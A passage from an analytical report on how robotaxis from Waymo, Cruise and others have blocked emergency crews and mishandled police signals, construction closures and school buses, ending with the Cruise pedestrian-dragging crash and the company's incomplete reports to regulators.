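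The most contested case began on August 14, 2023, when a city bus hit a pedestrian, Sammy Davis, who died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital. According to a fire department memo, two stalled Cruise cars delayed the ambulance. The delay, "no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome", according to the memo as quoted by TechSpot.

Cruise denied this and showed its video to Understanding AI. According to the memo, the two cars blocked two lanes, but the video showed them one behind the other in a single lane, with other cars squeezing past on the right. One of the two left before paramedics had loaded the patient. The other stayed for about a minute afterward, until a fire truck backed up to let the ambulance around. That car had been stuck for more than six minutes in all. Cruise argued that the ambulance could have used the right lane, though that lane may have been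 too narrow.

The department later stated that its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that one minute was unlikely to have made a difference to someone so badly hurt. The case also shows that the memos, which crews write after an emergency, can be wrong about basic facts such as which lanes a car blocked.

In another dispute, a robotaxi blocked a lane in front of crews responding to a shooting that wounded nine people in the Mission District on June 9, 2023. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* reports that another lane was open. The department was concerned that the same thing could happen on a narrower street.

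During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Its account does not include what happened to the patient.

### The Austin shooting

By March 1, 2026, Waymo had been given more than two years to work on Luttropp's three requests. That night, during the response to a mass shooting in Austin, blockages on Nueces Street and at Sixth and Guadalupe tested Waymo's progress on all three.

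The car on Nueces Street blocked the ambulance for more than a minute, according to ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, or about two minutes, according to AI Directory's summary of later complaints from Austin officials. The emergency medical service said the blockage briefly affected access for one ambulance, and The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that it did not significantly hinder the response. This may be because other crews were already there. The service said its first units reached the scene in 57 seconds, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Robotaxi Briefly Blocks Austin Ambulance During Mass Shooting Response*.

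WHMI reported that footage from the scene showed the car alternately moving and stopping while witnesses shouted at it. An officer who reached the car told its operator that it had to move because of an active shooter. By most accounts, the officer then drove it away. If so, manual control worked, but using it took a police officer away from a shooting.

The alert system did not work as the city expected. City staff told a council meeting on April 29 that companies are supposed to set up a geofence, a digital boundary that keeps their cars out, extending about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. The Austin Chronicle reported that the geofence was not set up quickly that night, and that an emergency medical commander described the area as "significantly smaller" than expected.

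A prompt, full-sized geofence might have kept the car off Nueces Street, so the failure started before its U-turn. The car doesn't need to recognize an ambulance or understand what a crew needs for a geofence to work, but a person must learn of the emergency and set the boundary. In Austin, there were about eight minutes to do that between the first 911 call and the blockage.

At Guadalupe, police and firefighters spent several minutes trying to direct the waiting cars by hand. Waymo (2024) had announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed on a closed course that Waymo's cars could recognize officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. A closed-course test can show that a system is capable of something, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the system will do it at 2 a.m., with several robotaxis in a line and ambulances behind them.

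Waymo did not attend the April meeting. It told the Chronicle that it had already given officials a detailed, confidential account of the event, including lessons learned and planned improvements. Officials may know what the car on Nueces Street detected, but that information is not public.

### The Los Angeles standoff

At about 3:40 a.m. on November 28, 2025, a Waymo car carrying a passenger drove through an intersection where Los Angeles police were arresting a driver at gunpoint after chasing a stolen vehicle. Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff* describes the suspect lying face down in the street as the car turned left and passed his truck. Officers told the car to leave. It appeared to slow down and signal a right turn while it kept moving.

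Waymo said that the car had come to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an open one, where other vehicles were also driving. It said the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. The police said that they had not yet closed the area to traffic and that the car had not affected their tactics, according to *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025).

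It is debatable whether the car broke a social expectation here. If human drivers were using the same street, the car was following their example, as Landolfi and Dragan recommended when a car is unsure of the rules. But even with the road open, many drivers who saw officers aiming guns at a man on the ground would have stopped well short or turned around, and the passenger had no practical way to make that choice.

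### What NHTSA wrote

In a July 8 letter to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" over the past several months. The letter does not name companies or give the number or dates of the incidents. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites at least six emergencies through March 2026 in which responders had to take control of Waymo cars. In June, an officer moved another Waymo car to clear the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

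Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" An edge case is a situation at the limits of what designers planned for. Developers can reasonably leave some edge cases until later if each is rare enough. Fires and medical calls are routine in a city, even though no two fires look the same to a car's sensors. San Francisco's busiest fire engine answered about 9,100 calls in a year, or roughly 25 a day.

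He called the inability to "detect and appropriately respond to such situations" a "functional insufficiency". In the ISO 21448 standard, that term covers gaps in the specification as well as poor performance, so a company can't rebut this criticism by showing that every component worked as designed.

The letter does not cite the standard, which is poorly suited to cases of blocked ambulances. Koopman and Widen explain that the standard defines harm as injury to people and treats crashes as the main source of losses. A car that stops to avoid a crash may meet the standard while delaying an ambulance. They propose widening the definition of a loss to include harm to society, with robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles as their main example.

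The word "pattern" may also matter legally. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA treats a behavior or design flaw as a safety defect when the agency can link it to a pattern of losses. Morrison had announced the pattern, but Axios reported that NHTSA had not opened an investigation into it.

Most of the letter is about how the vehicles responded to emergencies. It first complains that they drove into emergency scenes and blocked crews' paths, but gives no cause for either. Its third complaint is that they failed to "recognize and respond to" flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. That phrase covers both detection and response, so a reader can't tell whether the cars failed to detect the flares or detected them and drove on. The demand that the technology support crews and "get out of the way" is only about response. A developer could answer the letter with better cameras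 or better planning software, and Morrison didn't indicate which the incidents called for.

### What the developers answered

Waymo declined to comment to Axios on the letter. Its earlier replies to similar complaints had changed little since 2023. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reported Waymo's response in April 2026, after emergency workers criticized its cars in a private meeting. Waymo said their feedback had improved its service and that it had trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person. It went further at a March hearing on the San Francisco power outage, where it apologized and described changes to its driving system, more training for its hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not tell city supervisors how many remote staff it had for each car.

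Morrison had promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Neither NHTSA nor the companies appear to have published the developers' proposals. On July 30, the agency asked for public comment on new guidance that would cover interactions with emergency crews and remote assistance (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). The meetings did not necessarily lead to this guidance, because NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which accompanied the July 8 letter, had already announced that drafting was under way. The July 30 package also allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years.

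Congressman Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would turn parts of the letter into law. One provision would give robotaxi companies two minutes to comply with an official notice to keep out of an area. To keep Nueces Street clear in Austin, officials would have had to send that notice within about six minutes of the first 911 call.

### Applying the working test

The working test is whether a car would still have acted wrongly if it had correctly identified everything in the scene. The table shows the results for 13 of the incidents above, chosen because their accounts are relatively detailed.

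| Incident | Evidence of what the car detected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with fire truck, August 17, 2023 | Cruise said buildings hid the truck until late | Perception error |
| Caution tape and wires, March 21, 2023 | None | Undetermined |
| Blocked ladder positions, Post and Larkin | None | Undetermined |
| Stop between engine and burning car | None | Undetermined |
| Turn in front of fire engine, Palou Street | It stopped after turning | Undetermined |
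| Swerve toward fire truck, Dolores Street | It first moved aside | Undetermined |
| Blocked fire truck, Station 36 | It left when the truck backed away | Undetermined |
| Stop on fire hose, January 24, 2023 | None | Undetermined |
| Failure to stop for backing engine, Lincoln Way | None | Undetermined |
| Stalled cars near ambulance, August 14, 2023 | Video of their positions only | Undetermined |
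| Nueces Street, Austin | Waymo said it yielded to an ambulance | Expectation failure |
| Sixth and Guadalupe, Austin | None | Undetermined |
| Los Angeles standoff | Waymo said it turned away from a blocked street | Undetermined |

Eleven of the 13 cases remain undetermined. These cases attracted attention because they were unusual or serious, so the proportion cannot be used as an estimate for emergency incidents in general. Both of the other classifications depend on a company's description of its own car. Calling the August 17 crash a perception error uses the term loosely, because cameras cannot see through a building. The classification assumes that the car could have detected the siren earlier and would have stopped if it had.

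The Dolores Street and Station 36 cases come closest to showing whether a failure was one of perception or expectation. On Dolores Street, the car moved aside for the truck, so it had probably detected the truck. The swerve was a perception error if the car then lost track of the truck, but an expectation failure if the car was still tracking it and treated its duty to yield as over. At Station 36, the car seems to have been waiting for something. It may have recognized the fire truck and waited anyway, or mistaken it for an ordinary truck.

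The vehicle's log could settle both cases, but perhaps not some of the others. The test covers only the automated system, and both companies admitted that remote advisors made mistakes in some San Francisco incidents. If an advisor told a car to stay where it was, the car could have recognized the fire engine and planned a workable way to clear the engine's path, but still blocked it.

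## Police signals, closed lanes and school buses

A driver with a green light or an open lane can normally keep going. A police officer's raised hand, a road crew's cones or a school bus's extended stop arm temporarily overrides that rule. Robotaxis have failed to follow each of these signals. These failures are easier to study than most cases of blocked ambulances and fire engines, because several led to recalls and a recall filing has to describe the defect.

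### What a planner has to represent

To follow a temporary instruction, a planner needs to represent who has the authority to give it, what it requires, how far it extends and when it ends.

| Instruction | Who has authority | What the driver must do | How far it reaches | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signals at an intersection | A police officer or other authorized person | Stop, or go despite a red light | The lanes the officer is directing | The officer gives a new signal or leaves |
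| Coned-off freeway lane | The road agency or its contractor | Keep out | From the first cone to the last, including the gaps | The crew removes the cones |
| Traffic break | A highway patrol officer | Stay behind the patrol car | Every lane in that direction, and the shoulder | The officer stops weaving and lets traffic go |
| School bus stop arm | The bus driver, under state law | Stop and stay stopped | Usually both directions, unless a median divides the road | The driver retracts the arm and turns off the red lights |

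The traffic break is probably the least familiar of the four. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding everyone behind them, often so a crew can clear debris or a crash farther on. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but slowed down and stayed back. A planner that has no representation of traffic breaks might classify the patrol car as a slow vehicle that can't keep its lane, which is reasonable to overtake under the ordinary rules.

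A car can detect objects correctly without identifying how much of the road an instruction covers. In a lane closure, the cones stand several meters apart. A car can detect every cone, measure the gaps accurately and find that it fits through one. Drivers infer the closure from the row of cones, and that inference has to hold for the whole length of the lane, even where the cones are far apart.

When a police officer stops a driver and a truck then passes between them, the driver knows that the order still stands. An automated planner revises its path many times a second, so it has to store the order and have a rule for discarding it. The car will set off into cross traffic if the planner discards the order too early, and may stay stopped after the officer has left if the planner keeps it too long.

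A valid instruction can also conflict with the vehicle's operating limits. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police direct it along a route that leads to a highway it is not allowed to use. Obeying would take the car outside its operational design domain, and refusing could block the road the police are trying to clear.

### Construction zones in the spring

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The following April, its cars drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19, according to Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo's safety committee first met about these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company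 had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on June 8.

According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, which suggests a perception error. In the Bay Area, the system gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognize that it was in a construction zone. Giving other hazards too much weight would be an expectation failure, since a car could do that even if it identified every cone correctly. Failing to recognize the zone could be a perception error, or it could mean that the car detected the cones but didn't infer a closure from them. The "and/or" therefore leaves unclear whether the Bay Area cases involved perception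 errors, expectation failures or both.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account is consistent with a planner that gave more weight to merging traffic than to the cones. But a passenger can't see what the system has detected, and the car might have behaved the same way if it had misinterpreted the cones.

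Waymo updated the software between June 16 and June 29 and began returning its cars to freeways on June 25. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered a zone anyway.

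Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argued that a company that put safety first would have begun a serious investigation after the April 11 entry, without waiting for five more. Koopman counted this as the third time Waymo had made a quick fix, had more incidents and then issued a recall. The other two fixes concerned driving into flooded areas and passing school buses. Koopman wrote this in June, before anyone could tell how the new software would perform.

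### The freeway events of autumn 2026

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers, who cites the recall documents. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the filing on both events.

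These are probably the three cars that, according to the California DMV, entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the entries to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places them in the previous week, which fits November 9. The date matters because the software update came between the two. Even if Potter's date for Burlingame is right, the filing still records three entries on November 9.

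Rivers reports that the day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car came up behind a California Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. In footage that Potter describes, an officer cut across the Waymo's path to make it reduce speed.

The car tried to go around the patrol cars, so it had very likely detected them as vehicles. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had identified them as police cars with their lights on. If it had, this was an expectation failure, because the car lacked only the ability to interpret what the officers were doing. If it had classified them as ordinary traffic, a correct label might have been enough to keep it back. The incident is therefore undetermined under the working test.

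The car hit nothing, but the consequences could have been serious. People clearing debris beyond a traffic break may be standing in the lanes, relying on the patrol car to keep traffic away. Hogan thinks the car would probably have avoided hitting anyone, given how well Waymo's cars avoid collisions, but considers even a small chance of hitting someone unacceptable.

On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit, taking its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The public learned of the restriction on November 17. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. He said the entries had continued after restrictions and corrective actions in May.

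To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. The condition covers both detection and response, so better cone detection alone would not satisfy it. This avoids the ambiguity in the June filing.

Waymo paused driverless freeway trips everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, although the DMV has authority only in California. Trips on ordinary streets continued, and the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

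Waymo emphasized that the Highway 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The absence of injuries is relevant, but "isolated" is hard to reconcile with 11 incidents in 40 days. The description would make more sense if it meant that the incidents were rare compared with the closures Waymo's cars handled correctly, which Waymo could support with a count of those closures.

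Comparing spring with autumn doesn't clearly show whether the June software helped. The June filing lists 13 entries over 38 days, with freeway driving restricted for part of that time. The autumn total was similar, but Waymo's fleet had grown and its cars may have driven many more freeway miles. The autumn incidents also involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

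Counting cars is also misleading because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. The 13 spring entries happened on only three dates. A closure that the software misunderstands can lead to seven incidents in a day on a busy route but only one on a quiet road. A better measure of how often the software misunderstands closures would be the share that at least one car entered. The number of cars that entered each closure would then show how quickly Waymo noticed and stopped sending more.

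### The two November recalls

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Each appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

Reports differ on the size of that fleet. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, notes one press report that gives 3,871. NHTSA also listed 3,871 units, all fifth-generation, in its letter acknowledging the June construction-zone recall. The press report almost certainly repeated the June figure by mistake, so 4,488 is the right count for November.

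Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane recall. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and response. For now, Waymo is preventing further incidents by keeping its driverless cars off freeways, but this doesn't correct the software.

Waymo completed an update to remedy the problem with hand-directed intersections on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer.

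This detail helps explain why cars had failed to stay stopped for hand signals. It suggests that the system stopped following the order when it could no longer detect the person who gave it. If so, the system had correctly recognized the gesture and the officer's authority but was wrong about when the order ended.

The working test fits this case poorly. The system would presumably have stayed where it was if it had continued to detect the officer, so a literal reading makes the collision a perception error. A camera can't see through a truck, but neither can the driver in the next lane, who still follows the order. The practical remedy is for the system to remember the order until there is good reason to think it has ended, which is closer to the remedy for an expectation failure.

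Applying the test means imagining a single moment in which every object in the scene is correctly identified. This works well for a fire hose lying across a road, but less well for instructions that still apply after the car can no longer see the person who gave them. Mistakes with these instructions would show up directly in a log of when the system received and discarded each one.

After a completed update, every car has the new software, but the software may still not work. Waymo's experience with school buses is the longest test so far of whether it does.

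### Why the cars passed school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus. The car approached from a side street on the bus's right, according to NHTSA's letter notifying Waymo of its investigation. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended both its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report.

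The Austin school district told NHTSA about 19 documented incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected to the fault, from September 25 to November 14. The two totals measure different things, since police don't write a citation for every violation and a car could pass a bus for a reason other than the fault.

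Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on December 10. Its cars had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus, then moved off before the driver had turned off the lights or retracted the arm. They did so because the system had determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

Waymo had designed the system to avoid holding up buses. That is usually good driving, and fire departments have been asking for robotaxis to get better at something very similar. But when a school bus has its stop arm out, the car must stay stopped, even if the bus seems to be trying to move. The system applied its ordinary rule about buses when the stop arm should have overridden it.

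Waymo's software already favored getting out of the way, but the cars started passing school buses only after a release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions caused it to classify the car as impeding a bus more often.

An invented planner shows how a change in prediction can expose an older mistake in priorities. Suppose the planner assigns a cost to each option and chooses the cheaper one. The cost of staying depends on p, the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus:

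cost of staying = 10 × p

cost of passing the stop arm = 4

If the old prediction software estimates p at 0.2, the penalty for staying is 2, which is below the penalty of 4 for passing, so the car stays. If the new software estimates p at 0.6 in the same scene, the penalty for staying is 6 and the car goes. The mistake is the penalty for passing, which is far too low when children may be getting off the bus. It did no harm before because p never rose above 0.4. An engineer could restore the old predictions, but the next release could expose the same mistake. It would be safer to prohibit the car from passing an extended stop arm, whatever the value of p.

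Waymo's planner is more complicated than this, but the remedy in its filing is of the second kind. The updated system no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The update also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses.

On this account, the violations were expectation failures. The cars had detected the bus and begun to respond to its signals, and under the working test a wrong prediction isn't a perception error. This is one of the clearest examples in the public record because Waymo identified both the conflicting duties and the release that made the conflict visible. But the explanation is Waymo's own, and it applies only to cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then went on. A car that never reacted to the bus might have failed to detect the stop arm.

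Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analyzing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On October 30, the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release, and it updated the cars in stages from November 5 to November 17. On December 2, its safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall added a public explanation and the date the update was finished, which anyone could use to check later incidents.

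### Whether the fix worked

Doubts about the fix began almost immediately, when Austin school officials reported at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Both could be true, since people also pass stopped school buses illegally. But doing better than human drivers doesn't show that Waymo had removed the defect it described.

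On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's entry on the query.

This is good evidence that violations continued. It is tempting to conclude that they also became more frequent, but the two periods had very different lengths. From the first known event on September 22 to the remedy date, there were about 40 school days. From the remedy date to the opening of the query, there were roughly 170, allowing for holidays. With invented counts of violations, the comparison might look like this:

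| | Before the remedy date | After the remedy date |
|---|---|---|
| School days | 40 | 170 |
| Violations | 20 | 30 |
| Violations per school day | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Here 60 percent of the violations came after the fix, yet the daily rate fell by about two-thirds. If the rate had stayed at 0.50 a day, the second period would have had 85 violations, or 81 percent of the total. So only a share above about four-fifths would indicate that the daily rate rose after the remedy date. "Most" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent, so it doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell.

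Counts of reported incidents also depend on how likely witnesses are to report them. By the end of 2025, Waymo's school bus violations had drawn a federal investigation, complaints from a school district and national news coverage. A bus driver who saw a robotaxi go past the stop arm in 2026 was probably more likely to report it than one who saw the same thing in September 2025. That would increase the later count even if the cars had not changed.

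School days are only a rough measure of exposure, meaning how many opportunities the cars had to commit a violation. If each car met twice as many buses in 2026 as in 2025, the same daily number of violations would represent half the risk per encounter. If Waymo had started routing its cars away from schools in the afternoon, violations could fall without any improvement in how the cars behaved around a bus. The most useful measure would be:

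violation rate = illegal passes / encounters with a bus showing its stop signals

Waymo should be able to calculate this rate. Its monitoring found the first known event even though police had issued no citation, and by October 2025 its engineers had noticed that the rate of such events was rising. But the recall filing gives neither the rate nor the number of encounters. NHTSA would need both figures for each software version to judge the fix, preferably broken down by city, because road layouts and bus drivers' habits vary.

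Even a large fall in that rate would not fully answer the question, because the fix addressed one cause. If the 30 later violations in the example had all involved cars that stopped and then moved off to avoid blocking the bus, the fix would have made that fault rarer without removing it. If all 30 had involved cars that failed to detect the stop arm, the fix could have worked as designed and still left children exposed to another fault. NHTSA would therefore also need to know, for each violation, whether the car stopped at all and why it proceeded.

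At least one decision to proceed came from a remote assistant rather than the software. In the January 2026 incident in Austin, two months after the remedy date, the assistant wrongly told the car that it could pass the bus. NHTSA's count of incidents after the fix may include this one, even though it gives little evidence about whether the fix worked.

The car may have requested help because its software could not determine whether the stop instruction still applied. If so, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Preventing the violation would take a better view for the assistant, better training, or a rule that remote advice can't override an extended stop arm. Changing how the planner weighs blocking a bus would not have prevented it.

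Such a rule would also cause problems. A stop arm can jam in the extended position, and a bus driver may wave traffic past. In either case, someone would have to override the rule or come out and move the car. The June remedy for construction zones has a similar drawback. It gives remote assistants a larger part when a car has already entered a closed lane, and an assistant who misreads the cones could send the car farther in.

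## When stopping causes the harm

A robotaxi whose software can't determine what a signal or a row of cones requires will usually slow down, request help from a remote assistant and wait for an answer. This makes a collision less likely, but the waiting car takes up road that other people may need. The problem is worst when much of a fleet waits at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco in December 2025.

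### From uncertainty to a stop

Suppose a car approaches an intersection where the traffic lights have lost power. Its software has to work out whether the lights are off or the cameras have failed to detect a lit one. While that is unclear, the planner slows the car, which gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. The car halts at the line, as it would at a stop sign. If the software is then confident enough, the car takes its turn. Otherwise it sends a request to a remote assistant and stays where it is until someone answers.

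Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) about a similar process. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and an answer usually comes promptly. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, some companies' vehicles try to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if the connection fails or is too slow.

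It is less clear what to call the wait itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver wouldn't is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. He wants SAE International to add a "floor" to the minimal risk condition so not every stop would qualify.

Slowing down reduces the danger of a collision. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 20 to 10 miles an hour loses three-quarters of its energy, and a stationary car can't run into anyone. Waiting also resolves some doubts. If a van hides part of a crosswalk, a person behind it will probably step out within a few seconds. But a dark traffic light will look the same after ten minutes, so the car needs either outside help or a rule for proceeding without it.

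Tandon and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Other drivers can go around it on a wide street, but on a narrow one they, possibly including an ambulance driver, may have to wait or swerve into the oncoming lane.

### Why many cars stop together

If one human driver freezes at a traffic light that has lost power, the next driver will probably go. Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so a scene too uncertain for one will likely stop the next.

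Two cities could each have 800 robotaxis, with each car getting stuck once every 100 days on average. In the first city, the causes are unrelated, so about eight cars get stuck each day in different places. In the second, no car gets stuck for 99 days, and on the hundredth all 800 stop within an hour. On that day, the second city needs far more people to free the cars. Stuck cars can also trap each other. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the San Francisco outage, and thinks that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent.

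A small version of this happened in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood in August 2023. About ten Cruise cars stopped close together in the travel lanes at the same time and could not clear the road, blocking access to a neighborhood with narrow streets. Tandon and colleagues take the case from a filing in which the city asked the CPUC to reconsider Cruise's expanded service, so the account comes from an opponent of the expansion. They classify the stop as a control failure but give no cause. The timing suggests a shared cause, such as a software fault or a lost connection, but one car could also have stopped first and blocked the rest.

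Tandon and colleagues suggest that disabled cars pull over to a safe place before stopping. That would help a single car, but ten cars disabled on the same few blocks would need the same few spaces.

Breakdowns can stop even more cars at once. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Associated Press. Some passengers were stuck in the middle of fast-moving traffic. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis, Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

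Cars can also share a weakness unrelated to driving decisions. In July 2026, Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### A pullover with a person under the car

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to move out of the travel lane, which usually helps other road users, but the pedestrian was still underneath.

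*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side at a green light. The pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise system predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

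| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise system drops its track of her, then classifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid any contact |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its system registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
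| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest on top of her |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, too short for a remote assistant to look at anything. Cruise had designed its cars to stay still after some types of collision and to pull over out of traffic after many others. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the system wrongly classified this collision as lateral and therefore pulled over. The recall covered 950 systems, and Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

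Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At the 50 million miles a quarter that Waymo now drives, a fault that common would cause between two and 20 such collisions a year.

Under the working test, the dragging was a perception error. If the system had identified a person under the car, it would presumably have stayed still. But the design also relied too heavily on correct identification. The car had braked because something in the road ahead might be a vulnerable road user, which was already reason for caution. A rule to stay still after such an impact until a person had checked the scene would have protected the pedestrian despite the misclassified collision. *Lessons from the Cruise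 Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same point about waiting for remote confirmation.

Koopman speculates that criticism of earlier strandings may have encouraged Cruise to program its cars to clear the road quickly. If he is right, an effort to reduce one kind of harm from stopping contributed to a much worse injury.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise met with NHTSA by video call the next morning. Its employees left the dragging out of their spoken summary. When they tried to show the footage, technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave the agency the full video later that day.

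The federal crash form calls for a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise's one-day report on October 3 and ten-day report on October 11 did not describe what the car did after its first stop. The company first reported the dragging in an update on November 3. NHTSA therefore had a video of the dragging for a month before the crash report mentioned it. Anyone classifying the incident from the written narrative alone during that month would have missed its most important event.

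Other officials got different accounts. San Francisco's transportation, police and fire departments saw the full video on October 3 and discussed the dragging, according to Koopman. The California DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. A CPUC staff member declared in a filing (CPUC, 2023) that Cruise's representative had not disclosed the pullover or offered any video that day. By the time of these discussions, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging.

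The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting to providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. It also paid the CPUC $112,500, the maximum penalty of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024).

NHTSA's order also led Cruise to review its past crash reports and add missing details about the automated system to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. People outside the company, including those who use the crash data, had little chance of noticing these gaps.

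### Dark signals in San Francisco

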